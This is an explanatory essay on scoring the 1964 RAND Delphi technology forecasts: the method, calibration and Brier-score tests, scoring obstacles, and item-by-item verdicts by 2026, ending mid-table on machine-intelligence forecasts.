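# What the Scoring of 1960s Technology Delphi Panels Teaches About AI Expert Surveys

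## What were the technology Delphi panels of the 1960s?

The Delphi method collects forecasts from experts. An organiser questions a panel in several rounds, keeps the members' answers anonymous, and shows everyone a summary of the group's answers before the next round. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, that worked largely on military questions, developed the method in the 1950s. Its best-known early use is the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), for which Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer, a RAND staff member, questioned 82 people about the next fifty years. Their questions included when more than a hundred technologies would arrive, from cheap desalination of sea water to a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. Most of the dates they collected have now passed, so the forecasts can be checked. Surveys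 that ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people pose much the same kind of question, but their longer-range answers can't be checked yet.

### Why RAND wanted an alternative to the committee

RAND's staff had to advise on technologies that did not exist, and they had few tools for this. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, recalls simulation games, in which people acted out the parts of nations, and "genius forecasting", which meant asking one expert or one panel. A little-known RAND project of the time pooled the tips of horse-racing handicappers, who publish forecasts every day and learn the result within 24 hours. The project sought a way to combine their tips that would beat any single handicapper. Delphi, jokingly named after the Greek oracle, came next.

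In the first Delphi experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a set amount (Brown, 1968, *Delphi Process*). They answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about three times the smallest in the last. RAND released the results only about ten years later. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the purpose of the method as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Nobody could look up the true number of bombs, so the experiment showed that the experts' estimates moved closer together but not whether they became more accurate.

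Norman Dalkey, who developed the method with Helmer, gave the reasons for using a Delphi instead of a meeting at a 1967 symposium on *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*. Psychologists had found that the person who talks most tends to sway a group's opinion, and that success in swaying a group has no significant correlation with competence on the problem. Delphi panellists therefore answer anonymously. Meetings also produce a lot of irrelevant and repetitive talk, so the organisers of a Delphi control what goes back to the panel, usually a statistical summary and a digest of the arguments. Finally, people in a meeting feel pressure to agree before it ends. A Delphi panel never has to agree, because the organisers report both the middle answer and the spread.

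### The 1964 study

Gordon and Helmer wanted to forecast the next ten to fifty years and to try out a forecasting technique at a time when there was, in their words, a "near-vacuum" of tested ones. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. The science, automation and space panels mostly gave dates for future developments. The population panel projected birth and death rates to 2050. The war panel gave probabilities of another major war within 10 and within 25 years, and rated 42 proposals for avoiding one. The weapons panel gave two dates for each weapon system, one assuming things went on as they were and the other assuming a crash programme. In the last round, it gave a date that took into account how likely a crash programme was.

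The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff and 7 were RAND consultants, so slightly over half had a tie to the institution running the exercise. There were 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, 9 social scientists, 5 writers, 4 operations analysts and one military officer. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part, as did Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, and the philosopher Carl Hempel. The group was hand-picked, and Gordon later warned that a panel's results do not predict what a larger population, or even a different Delphi panel, would answer.

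Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, between mid-1963 and early 1964. On average, a panel returned 14.5 completed forms per round, but the respondents changed between rounds. The science panel returned 15, 11, 18 and 23 forms in its four rounds, and only about 8% of its members answered all four, while 47% answered just one. The weapons panel was the steadiest, with 40% answering all four. Every respondent also received the other panels' questionnaires. Some respondents also filled in those questionnaires, and the organisers counted them as members of those panels too. When a panel's middle answer moves between rounds, part of the movement may therefore come from different people answering rather than from members revising their views.

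### One item through the rounds

The science panel's work on hereditary disease illustrates the procedure. The first questionnaire asked members to name major inventions and breakthroughs that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, without giving them a list of inventions. The organisers condensed the replies into 49 items, one of which was chemical control over heredity through molecular biology.

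In the second round, each member spread the probability of each event over several time intervals, the last of them after 2013. The organisers used these probabilities to work out the member's **50% year**, the year by which that person gave the event a 50% chance of happening. For example, someone who gives an invention a 20% chance of arriving by 1975 and a 30% chance of arriving between 1975 and 1985 has a 50% year of 1985.

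They then summarised the panel by its **median**, the middle answer, and its **quartiles**, the answers below which a quarter and three quarters of the panel fall. Suppose seven people answer 1970, 1975, 1980, 1985, 1995, 2010 and "never". The median is 1985, and the quartiles are 1975 and 2010. The **quartile range** is the distance between the quartiles, here 35 years. The median can still be found when someone answers "never", whereas an average can't be calculated.

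For the heredity item, the median 50% year was 1993, with quartiles of 1982 and 2033. The organisers thought this range was too wide, so in the third round they told the panel that its members agreed it would happen but disagreed about when. They also tightened the wording and asked anyone whose date fell well outside the middle of the group to give a reason. In the fourth round they reported the majority opinion, that it would happen by 2000, and the minority's argument for a later date or never. The dissenters thought doctors would have to intervene while the embryo was developing out of reach in the womb, so researchers would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside the body.

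| Round | What the panel was dating | Median | Quartiles | Quartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 51 years |
| 3 | Feasibility of chemical control over hereditary defects | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 26 years |
| 4 | Feasibility, not necessarily acceptance, of chemical control over some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 20 years |

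The question in the bottom row is different from and easier than the one in the top row, and the panel's membership changed in between. These changes could explain the differences in the last column, as could experts persuading one another. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had narrowed the range, and they were even less sure what had moved the median.

After the second round, the organisers judged that the science panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of its 49 items. Of the other 39, they kept 17 at their own discretion and dropped the rest. The weapons panel suggested 58 systems, of which 26 were dropped because a majority thought them infeasible or of little use. The final charts give dates for 31 scientific breakthroughs, 25 developments in automation, 48 in space and 32 weapon systems. Scores based on these charts therefore leave out the items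 that the organisers and panels had dropped.

### Terms for judging a forecast

A narrow quartile range means the panellists agree with one another, not that any of them is confident. Ten people could all name 1990 as their 50% year while each thought 1970 and 2030 quite possible, and their quartile range would be zero. So there is no reason to expect half of all events to fall between a panel's quartiles, although readers often interpret the bars on such charts that way.

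Stated probabilities have good **calibration** if they match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days when she gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, about half the events on a long list should have happened by their 50% years. If far fewer than half have, the panel expected them too soon, and if far more have, it expected them too late.

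Calibration alone is a low bar. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a man who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about tomorrow. The **Brier score** catches this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

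Here $p_i$ is the probability given for question $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome, and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The man in the rainy town would average 0.21, and a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones should score lower.

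He is also an example of a **baseline**, a simple rival forecast to compare with the experts'. The 1964 study includes a good baseline for its population panel, a curve that simply continued past population growth. The panel's whole quartile range lay below that curve, and its median forecast was about 5.1 billion people in 2000. Checking whether demographic expertise improved the forecast requires comparing both the panel's forecast and the curve with the actual population, because a panel can come fairly close to the truth and still be less accurate than a simple extrapolation.

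### What the two authors found in their own data

Gordon and Helmer could not yet score the forecasts in 1964, so they looked for regularities in the answers. When they asked the same question more than once, the final quartile range was typically five eighths of the original. The automation panel converged least, to 73% of its starting range, while the other three panels that gave dates ended between 60% and 63%.

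They also found that panelists disagreed more about events further in the future. On average, the quartile range was about as wide as the distance from the present to the median date, and the median sat about a third of the way up from the lower quartile. For an event that the panel expected in $x$ years, the quartiles therefore lay roughly $\tfrac{2}{3}x$ and $\tfrac{5}{3}x$ years ahead. A median of 2000 was 36 years off, which gives typical quartiles of 1988 and 2024. By that standard, the panel's final answer on hereditary defects, 1990 to 2010, showed unusual agreement. The space panel's ranges were also remarkably narrow for events within the next 15 years, which they attributed to the firm timetable that its specialists expected the space programme to keep.

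The lopsided shape makes sense because panellists could not forecast an event for a date already past, but they could choose any future date, and some answered "never".

In several questionnaires, members of the science, automation and space panels also recorded their own uncertainty by giving both a 50% year and a 90% year, the dates by which they felt 50% and 90% confident that an event would have happened. For events with a median 50% year no later than 2000, the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far off, and most of the ratios fell between 1.6 and 2.0. An event with even odds by 1984, twenty years ahead, would thus reach 90% only around 2000. The automation panel's median 50% year for the IQ-test machine was 1990. If the usual ratio held, its members would not have felt 90% sure until about 2011. Quoting only the 1990 date makes the panel sound much surer than it was.

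### The studies that followed

Other organisations took up the idea quickly. Harper North ran research and development at TRW, a company that made engine valves and spacecraft. He and his assistant read a magazine article about the RAND study and set up their own, called the Probe. As North told the same 1967 symposium, 27 of the company's engineers and scientists listed technical events that might affect its business between 1966 and 1985, and gave each a date at 50% probability. Their forecasts filled a 50-page booklet of 401 events. North acknowledged that some events carried earlier dates than the things they depended on. He also said that the organisers had sent out the draft list with the dates already filled in, and that people agreed with the dates far more often than they objected. He suspected laziness, since agreeing takes no thought. For Probe II, then under way, TRW asked for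 three dates per event, at 20%, 50% and 90% probability, along with separate ratings of how desirable and how feasible the event was.

According to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Helmer left to co-found the institute in 1968. Gordon wrote several of its first reports. In 1969 the institute ran a new technology Delphi that repeated some of the 1964 items, so one can compare the dates that two panels, five years apart, gave for the same event. The method has since spread well beyond forecasting, and RAND now describes medicine as its most notable area of use.

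### What Gordon and Helmer claimed

Gordon and Helmer wrote that "no claims are made, or can be made" for the reliability of their predictions, citing the small panels, the uneven expertise within them and the possibility of unforeseeable breakthroughs. They conceded that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would come gradually. They argued only that, since governments were already planning ten to fifty years ahead on somebody's intuition, it seemed better to use the explicit intuitions of experts who had seen one another's views than to rely on unwritten hunches.

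They also distinguished forecasting, by which they meant mapping out possible futures, from predicting a single one. The distinction blurs in the middle of the report, where they combined the panels' median dates into portraits of the world in 1984 and 2000, written in the plain future tense. In the 1984 portrait, a permanent base will stand on the Moon, automatic translation will help people communicate, and personality-control drugs will be in wide and accepted use. But an event whose 50% year is 1984 has only even odds of happening by then, so a portrait built from many such events would almost certainly be wrong somewhere, even if every panellist were perfectly calibrated.

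Ten years later, Sackman (1974) was much harsher in a RAND report, *Delphi Assessment*. He called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, defended long-range forecasts. It granted that they are often and necessarily inaccurate, but argued that they can still be useful to planners if they help separate the uncertainty that better information would remove from the uncertainty that nobody can remove.

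## How can a forecast of a date be scored decades later?

The 1964 science panel gave reliable weather forecasts a median 50% year of 1975. Gordon and Helmer called such a year the "break-even" date, meaning that the event was as likely to happen after it as before. If forecasts became reliable in 1980, that one late arrival would be no more evidence against the panel than one tail is against a fair coin. Judging whether the panel's dates were any good requires a long list of items.

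The forecasts also have to be chosen without regard to which ones came true. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) had the consultancy Arb Research score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because these writers were famous for their fiction rather than for being right about the future. The 1964 charts meet this condition fairly well, because Gordon and Helmer fixed the list before anyone knew the outcomes, although they and the panels had already dropped many items from it.

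### The half-by-the-median test

If a panel is calibrated, about 20 of 40 items should happen by the panel's median year for each. The count will vary by luck, like the number of heads in 40 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 3.2$. A calibrated panel would therefore get between 14 and 26 about 95% of the time. Luck alone would hardly ever produce a count of 10 or 30.

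This margin assumes that the items are independent, like separate tosses, and technologies aren't. The space panel gave separate dates for a permanent Moon base, the manufacture of propellants on the Moon and a landing on Mars, but all of these needed governments to keep paying for human spaceflight. A single budget cut could delay them all. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the outcomes of two items, and each of $N$ items has probability $p$, the standard deviation of the count is

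$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

With a correlation as weak as $\rho = 0.1$, if one event happens by its median year, the chance that any other does so rises from 50% to 55%. This is enough to raise the standard deviation for 40 items from 3.2 to 7.0 and widen the range that luck can explain to roughly 6 to 34, so a count of 10 would no longer be surprising. Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ for the 1964 items, so a modest shortfall is only weak evidence against the forecasts.

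Another weakness of the test is that it uses only the total. A panel could give a median of 1985 to 20 certainties and 20 impossibilities. Exactly 20 would have happened by 1985, so the panel would pass, even though it couldn't tell a certainty from an impossibility. Computing the Brier score at each item's median year doesn't help, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

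### The 90% test

The panels' 90% years allow a sharper test. These typically lay 1.8 times as far off as the 50% years. Since 62 years have passed between 1964 and 2026, an item with median year $m$ has reached its 90% year if

$$1964 + 1.8\,(m - 1964) \le 2026, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m \le 1964 + \frac{62}{1.8} \approx 1998$$

More than nine in ten of the items with medians up to 1998 should have happened by now, because many of them passed their 90% years long ago. An item with a median of 1975, for example, reached its 90% year in about 1984.

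| Test on 40 items | Expected count | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened by its own 50% year | 20 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Happened by its own 90% year | 36 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The imaginary panel of certainties and impossibilities fails this test, because only 20 of its 40 events have happened when 36 should have. That shortfall is more than eight standard deviations if the items are independent and nearly four if they are weakly linked. The test is also easier to apply than the half-by-the-median test, since the scorer only counts what has happened by 2026 and doesn't have to decide whether something arrived in 1974 or 1976. But a panel that expected everything too late would pass with 40 out of 40, so the half-by-the-median test is still needed to detect that error.

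The ratio of 1.8 is only typical, and the usual range runs from 1.6 to 2.0. At 1.6, items with medians up to 2002 have reached their 90% years, but at 2.0 only those with medians up to 1995 have, so a cautious scorer would stop at 1995. The weapons panel gave no 90% years, so applying the test to its items means assuming the ratio from the other panels.

More importantly, the test treats medians of individual answers as if they were one forecaster's distribution. Suppose three panellists give an event probabilities of 95%, 90% and 40% of happening by 2000. Their 90% years might then be 1995, 2000 and "never", with a median of 2000, but the average of their probabilities for 2000 is 75%. The median 90% year can therefore overstate the panel's average confidence, and a failed test shows that the middle of the panel was overconfident, but not that every member was.

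### Events without a date

An event counts as a miss if its 50% or 90% year has passed and it hasn't happened. Measuring errors in years is harder, because events that haven't happened have no final error. If eleven items all had a median forecast of 1990, and five happened that year but six still haven't happened, the average error of the five with known dates is zero. That makes the panel look perfect, although it was at least 36 years too early on the other six. The median error avoids this problem if "not yet" is ranked after every known date. In this example, it is at least 36 years.

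Items whose median years are still ahead can't be misses yet, but some may already have happened, and leaving them out would discard the best evidence that a panel was too cautious. Counting only the early arrivals would be just as unfair. A fair score compares the share of all such items that have happened by 2026 with the probability the panel gave them of happening by then, which was below 50% in every case.

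Panellists could also answer "never", so a 50% year takes into account the chance that the event never happens. For a military force on the Moon, the space panel's lower quartile was 1999 and its median was "never", which amounts to a forecast that the event will probably not happen. The event happening could count against that forecast, but no date can prove it right. Where only a minority answered "never", the median is still a date, and the forecast is an ordinary miss if the event never happens.

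Gradual developments are harder to score. For something like synthetic food production, Gordon and Helmer asked panellists for the date from which its effect on society would "no longer be negligible". A scorer who waits until a technology is everywhere is therefore applying a stricter rule than the panel did, and will make the panel look too optimistic. But the rule sets no numerical threshold, and some items set a higher bar by asking about "widespread use". A sensible approach is to record the earliest and latest defensible dates, then run the tests with each.

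### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, often makes decisions that depend on what will happen in ten or more years. Luke Muehlhauser examined old forecasts on its behalf, hoping to learn how accurate forecasts that far ahead tend to be. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, and gave seven reasons.

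Imprecise wording affects the 1964 study most, and several of his examples come from it. One is a central data storage facility with "wide access" for information retrieval. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the date this came true could vary by decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. "Reliable weather forecasts" doesn't specify how accurate the forecasts must be. "General immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases could mean one universal vaccine, or widely delivered vaccines against several common diseases.

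Some of the vagueness comes from how later scorers copied out the forecasts. Muehlhauser took his examples from a spreadsheet that gives the weather item as a prediction that reliable forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988. Those years are the quartiles of the panel's answers, and nobody had offered them as a window for the event. Another of his examples, that automation will have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, comes from Gordon and Helmer's portrait of that year. The item behind it, on the IQ-test machine, is much clearer and defines "comprehend" as being able to answer test questions printed in English.

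The weather item stayed vague for a different reason. Gordon and Helmer reworded items when the panel disagreed, because they suspected that members were reading the question differently. The panel agreed well enough on weather forecasts after the second round, so in the third the organisers only asked whether anyone objected to "not within 5 but within 35 years". Members could have accepted that range while having different ideas of what was being forecast.

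Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right records. Muehlhauser mentions a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The scorers found two sources with substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The automation panel's forecast of a tenfold increase in investment in computers for process control has the same problem, since checking it requires a consistent record of that spending from 1964 onwards.

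Muehlhauser's third complaint is that forecasters rarely say how confident they are. Without knowing their confidence, we can't tell whether 50% of forecasts coming true is excellent or terrible. The 1964 study is much better than most in this respect, because its 50% and 90% years let us test its calibration.

It does suffer from his fourth obstacle, the lack of a baseline. In the political forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, each question had a fixed set of answers, so the experts could be compared with a random guesser, who would be right half or a third of the time. A question that asks in what year something will happen has no equivalent. A poll of educated non-experts in 1964, using the same questions, would have made a good baseline, but Gordon and Helmer didn't run one. Scoring can therefore show whether the panels' dates were calibrated, but not whether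 it took experts to produce them. The population forecasts are an exception, because they can be compared with a continuation of the existing trend.

The remaining obstacles don't prevent a count of what happened, but they limit what we can learn from it. Forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even for the best-known studies, nobody connected with the original work seemed to have gone back to check the results. Gordon and Helmer's conclusions list many ways to improve the method but set no date for checking the forecasts. Few studies were designed to show what made forecasts better or worse. The 1964 study had no randomly chosen control group, so we can't tell from the final score whether the feedback helped. Old forecasts may also differ too much from the ones people care about now. Muehlhauser compared them with forecasts by his colleagues, who wrote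 quickly and often loosely, while Tetlock's team chose its questions with great care.

### How scorers change the score

The scoring rule can distort results even when the facts aren't in dispute. Muehlhauser commissioned a study, completed by Mullins in 2018, that treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year. Muehlhauser points out that many of the forecasts made no such claim. A 1975 document forecast which antennas would make up the deep-space communication stations on Earth in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the employment rate of Canadian women at 55.2% in 1990. The actual rate was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the rate had reached 55% in 1985. The forecasts in the 1964 charts are about when things will happen,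 so this kind of scoring suits them better.

People also disagree about whether a prediction came true. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. Nine volunteers recruited directly by Armstrong rated 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated only 30% true or weakly true. Kurzweil himself rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", a total of 94%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

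Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a good score, but the gap also arose because he and Armstrong had divided the same book into different numbers of predictions. One of the volunteers gave an example in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and the volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Counted as one prediction, it would have been false. The items on the 1964 charts are numbered, which removes most of the freedom to choose how to count them, although some subjects, such as communication with extraterrestrials, appear on two panels' charts and could be counted twice.

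Several judges working separately are better than one, and Albright used judges this way for technology forecasts about 2000, which Muehlhauser (2016) examined in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Software may reduce the labor involved. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article and score them on Arb's scale, where 2 is right, 1 is ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 is wrong. The model gave the same score as Arb's human judges on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found, and its scores were generally harsher. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sample is small and Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's.

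Adding judges doesn't remove hindsight, because all of them know what happened. Someone who has used the internet will easily see it in "a central data storage facility with wide access", but a panellist in 1964 may have been picturing one building full of computers. Hindsight also affects how hard a forecast seems. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that a forecaster can raise an accuracy rate by adding obvious predictions, but that it is very tricky to tell afterwards which ones were obvious. Scorers can reduce the effect of hindsight on interpretation by using the original questionnaire to decide what each item meant before they look up any dates. They can't do much about its effect on judgments of difficulty, because that would require the baseline poll that nobody conducted.

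### Items that are clear on any reading

Muehlhauser grants that a vague forecast can still be judged true or false if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. By any reasonable definition, astronauts have landed on the Moon and returned, and no crew of ten lives there permanently. The ambiguous forecasts matter only if scoring them differently could change the overall result, which is easy to check.

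Suppose that 40 items have medians before 1998, and that by 2026 15 of them have clearly happened, 15 clearly haven't, and the other 10 depend on the reading. The true count is then between 15 and 25. The panel needs at least 36 to pass the 90% test, so it fails even if every doubtful item is counted in its favour. The half-by-the-median test might be less clear. If between 12 and 22 of the events had happened by their own median years, depending on the reading, a strict judge could reasonably call the panel too optimistic and a generous one could reasonably call it well calibrated.

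This works only if the scorer keeps the doubtful items in the count. Dropping them would bias the sample towards developments that are easy to check, such as spacecraft, and away from gradual changes in work, education and medicine. The panels may well have been better at forecasting one kind than the other, so the scorer should also break down the score by subject.

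## How did the 1964 RAND forecasts turn out?

Gordon and Helmer printed exact medians for about two dozen items and showed the others only as bars on their charts. Nineteen of the printed medians are now in the past, so those items can be used for the half-by-the-median test. The 90% test can use many more items, because it only requires a median no later than about 1995. Each chart lists its events in order of their medians, so a median that wasn't printed must fall between the printed ones on either side. For instance, the automation panel's chart places automated interpretation of medical symptoms between items with medians of 1979 and 1990, so it can be included in the 90% test.

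The verdicts below are this report's own. An event was "early" if it came before the panel's lower quartile, "about right" if between the quartiles, and "late" if after the upper quartile. "Not yet" means the median forecast date has passed and the event hasn't happened. "Unscorable" means nobody can date the event from the item's wording. Where two reasonable readings of an item give different verdicts, the more generous verdict comes first.

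### The items with printed dates

| Panel and item | Median | Quartiles | What happened | By the median year? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science: oral contraceptives or other cheap fertility control | 1970 | 1970–1983 | US regulators approved the pill in 1960, and millions used it by 1965 | Yes | Early |
| Science: synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | Carbon-fibre composites and Kevlar reached the market around 1970 | Yes | About right |
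| Science: reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Steady improvement, with no threshold to mark arrival | Depends | Unscorable |
| Science: widely accepted personality-changing drugs | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Tranquillisers were common by the 1970s and Prozac arrived in 1987, but doctors prescribe them for illness | Depends | Unscorable |
| Science: controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | A laboratory shot released more energy than its lasers delivered in 2022, but no power station exists | No | Not yet |
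| Science: regional weather control | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Cloud seeding has small, local effects | No | Not yet |
| Science: general immunisation | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Routine vaccines reached about three quarters of infants by 1990, but no universal vaccine exists | Depends | About right / not yet |
| Science: control of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Gene therapy worked in 2000, and regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment in 2023 | Depends | About right / late |
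| Science and automation: brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2020 and 2010 | 1990–never and 1985–2600 | A paralysed man moved a cursor with an implant in 2004, but no implant makes anyone cleverer | Depends | About right / not yet |
| Science: intelligent animals bred for low-grade labour | 2020 | 2020–never | Nobody has done this | No | Not yet |
| Automation: air traffic control tracking all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | US control centres finished computerising radar tracking in 1975, but some light aircraft still fly untracked | No | About right / not yet |
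| Automation: widespread automatic management decisions | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Common in industrial scheduling by the 1970s, but not in national planning | Depends | About right / not yet |
| Automation: machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | A chatbot did so on a verbal test in 2023 | No | Late |
| Automation: world agreements guaranteeing an economic minimum | 2024 | 2018–2100 | No such agreement exists | No | Not yet |
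| Space: uncrewed inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | US anti-satellite missiles stood ready from 1964, and a Soviet interceptor destroyed a target in 1968 | Depends | Early / about right |
| Space: global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat completed worldwide coverage in 1969 | No | About right |
| Space: crewed inspection of satellites in orbit | 1970 | 1970–1974 | A Gemini astronaut visited a spent rocket stage in 1966, and a Shuttle crew repaired a satellite in 1984 | Depends | Early / late |
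| Space: propellant and raw materials made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Nobody has done this | No | Not yet |
| Space: commercial ballistic transport around the Earth | 2000 | 1985–never | No service exists | No | Not yet |

Two of the 19 forecast events had clearly happened by their median years, and eight more had on a generous reading. A calibrated panel would average 9.5, so the panels look almost perfectly calibrated on the generous count of 10 and far too optimistic on the strict count of 2. The strict count is more than three standard deviations below the expected number if the items are independent, and about two if they have the weak correlation of 0.1 used earlier. Counting how many events happened by their median years therefore can't settle whether the panels were too optimistic. The 19 also aren't a fair sample, since most of the printed dates come from a list of items that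 Gordon and Helmer thought might have military uses.

The disagreement about immunisation goes back to the questionnaires. By the fourth round, the organisers described the majority view as extensive, though not necessarily universal, immunisation within about 20 to 40 years. The spread of childhood vaccination fits that description well. But vaccines already existed in 1964, and the chart's phrase "biochemical general immunization" suggests something new that would protect against bacteria and viruses in general. The forecast was clearly wrong if it is read that way.

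One of the study's best forecasts was about hereditary defects. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had given working immune systems to infants born with a severe inherited immune deficiency. They took bone-marrow cells from the infants, added a working copy of the faulty gene, and returned the cells. The dissenters on the science panel had expected a long delay because they thought researchers would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside the womb. The Paris team didn't need to do this because they treated the children after birth. The treatment later caused leukaemia in some of the children, but the panel was forecasting only when treatment would become feasible. Adding a gene is arguably not the same as modifying one, and on that stricter reading the forecast wasn't met until the gene-editing treatment of 2023.

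Another five developments have printed medians that are still far off or "never". These include control of gravity, with a median in the 2060s, and a military force on the Moon. None of the five has happened, which is what the panels expected.

### What has happened by 2026

The 90% test can use 62 items, identified from their order in the charts: the first 18 from the science panel, the first 18 from automation and the first 26 from space. All have median dates of 1994 or earlier. Some subjects appear twice because two panels answered similar questions, and each panel is scored on its own forecast.

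| Panel | Happened | Depends on the reading | Not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (18) | 9: desalination; cheap fertility control; ultra-light materials; language translators; organ transplants or prostheses; reliable weather forecasts; central data store; implanted artificial organs; self-replicating molecules | 7: simplified physical theory; personality drugs; X-ray and gamma-ray lasers; seabed mining; synthetic protein for food; ten times as many treatable psychoses; general immunisation | 2: fusion power; regional weather control |
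| Automation (18) | 10: store-to-bank links; simple teaching machines; sophisticated teaching machines; automatic libraries; legal search; grammatical translation; automated rapid transit; electronic prostheses; interpretation of medical symptoms; IQ above 150 | 8: tenfold investment in process-control computers; tracking of all aircraft; displacement of 25% of the work force; education as a respectable pastime; automatic management decisions; computers with "motivation by education"; robot servants and refuse collectors; tax computers with access to all business records | 0 |
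| Space (26) | 11: Soviet orbital rendezvous; US orbital rendezvous; satellite inspection and destruction; global satellite communications; US crewed lunar fly-by; Moon landing; laser communications; crewed satellite inspection; reusable boosters; reusable orbiting spacecraft; probes leaving the solar system | 7: satellites for weather prediction and control; rescue of stranded astronauts; ten-person science station; nuclear-powered ion engines; critical physics experiments in space; deep-space laboratories; reliable rainmaking | 8: Soviet crewed lunar fly-by; nuclear-reactor rockets; month-long Moon base; crewed Mars and Venus fly-bys; permanent Moon base; making breathable atmospheres on the Moon or planets; crewed Mars landing; propellant made on the Moon |

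The strict count is 30 out of 62 and the generous count is 52. If the panels' 90% years had been calibrated, at least 56 of the items should have happened by those years. The strict count is about eleven standard deviations too low if the items are independent and four if they are weakly linked. The generous count is only four items short, which could be chance.

But counting everything achieved by 2026 is lenient, since most of these items passed their 90% years decades ago. The space panel expected lasers to be ready for communication in space by 1970 at the latest, and the usual ratio puts the 90% year no later than about 1975. Operators only began using them this century. Grammatical translation and the IQ-test machine also arrived after their 90% years. Removing these three lowers the generous count to 49, which is nearly three standard deviations short of the expected number if the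 items are independent and about one if they are linked.

The panels' results also differed widely. On the generous count, 16 of the science panel's 18 items happened, about as many as expected, and all 18 of the automation panel's did. Only 18 of the space panel's 26 items happened, when at least 23 were expected. The shortfall is 3.5 standard deviations if the items are independent, or about 1.9 if they are weakly correlated. The smaller figure is the better guide because most of the items that didn't happen depended on a large human spaceflight programme.

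The space panel's near-term forecasts were excellent. Its chart places the Moon landing between 1968 and 1970, and the landing happened in July 1969. However, the panel expected a permanent base for ten people on the Moon by 1984, and nobody has landed there since December 1972. Gordon and Helmer put people on Mars in their portrait of 2000, but the panel expected a landing earlier. The chart lists the Mars landing before the manufacture of propellant on the Moon, so its median date was no later than 1990. The panel's forecast of a Soviet crewed flight around the Moon can no longer come true, because the Soviet Union has dissolved.

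The weapons panel isn't in either count, because its medians appear only as bars and its members gave no 90% years. Military secrecy also makes its forecasts hard to score. Some panellists couldn't use the classified work they knew about, and others didn't know what already existed. The panel placed trained porpoises or dolphins for anti-submarine reconnaissance near the end of its chart, after weapons it expected around 2000. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's look back at the study, reports that armed forces were already training marine mammals to find mines in 1964. Finding mines is a different task from finding submarines, but a panel with full access to military research would probably have chosen an earlier date.

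### The forecasts about machine intelligence

None of the automation panel's first 18 items has clearly failed to happen. The panel's record on machine intelligence depends on how well a machine has to perform to count.

| Item | Panel's median | Earliest defensible date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | Between 1971 and 1975 | About 1970 | 2010s |
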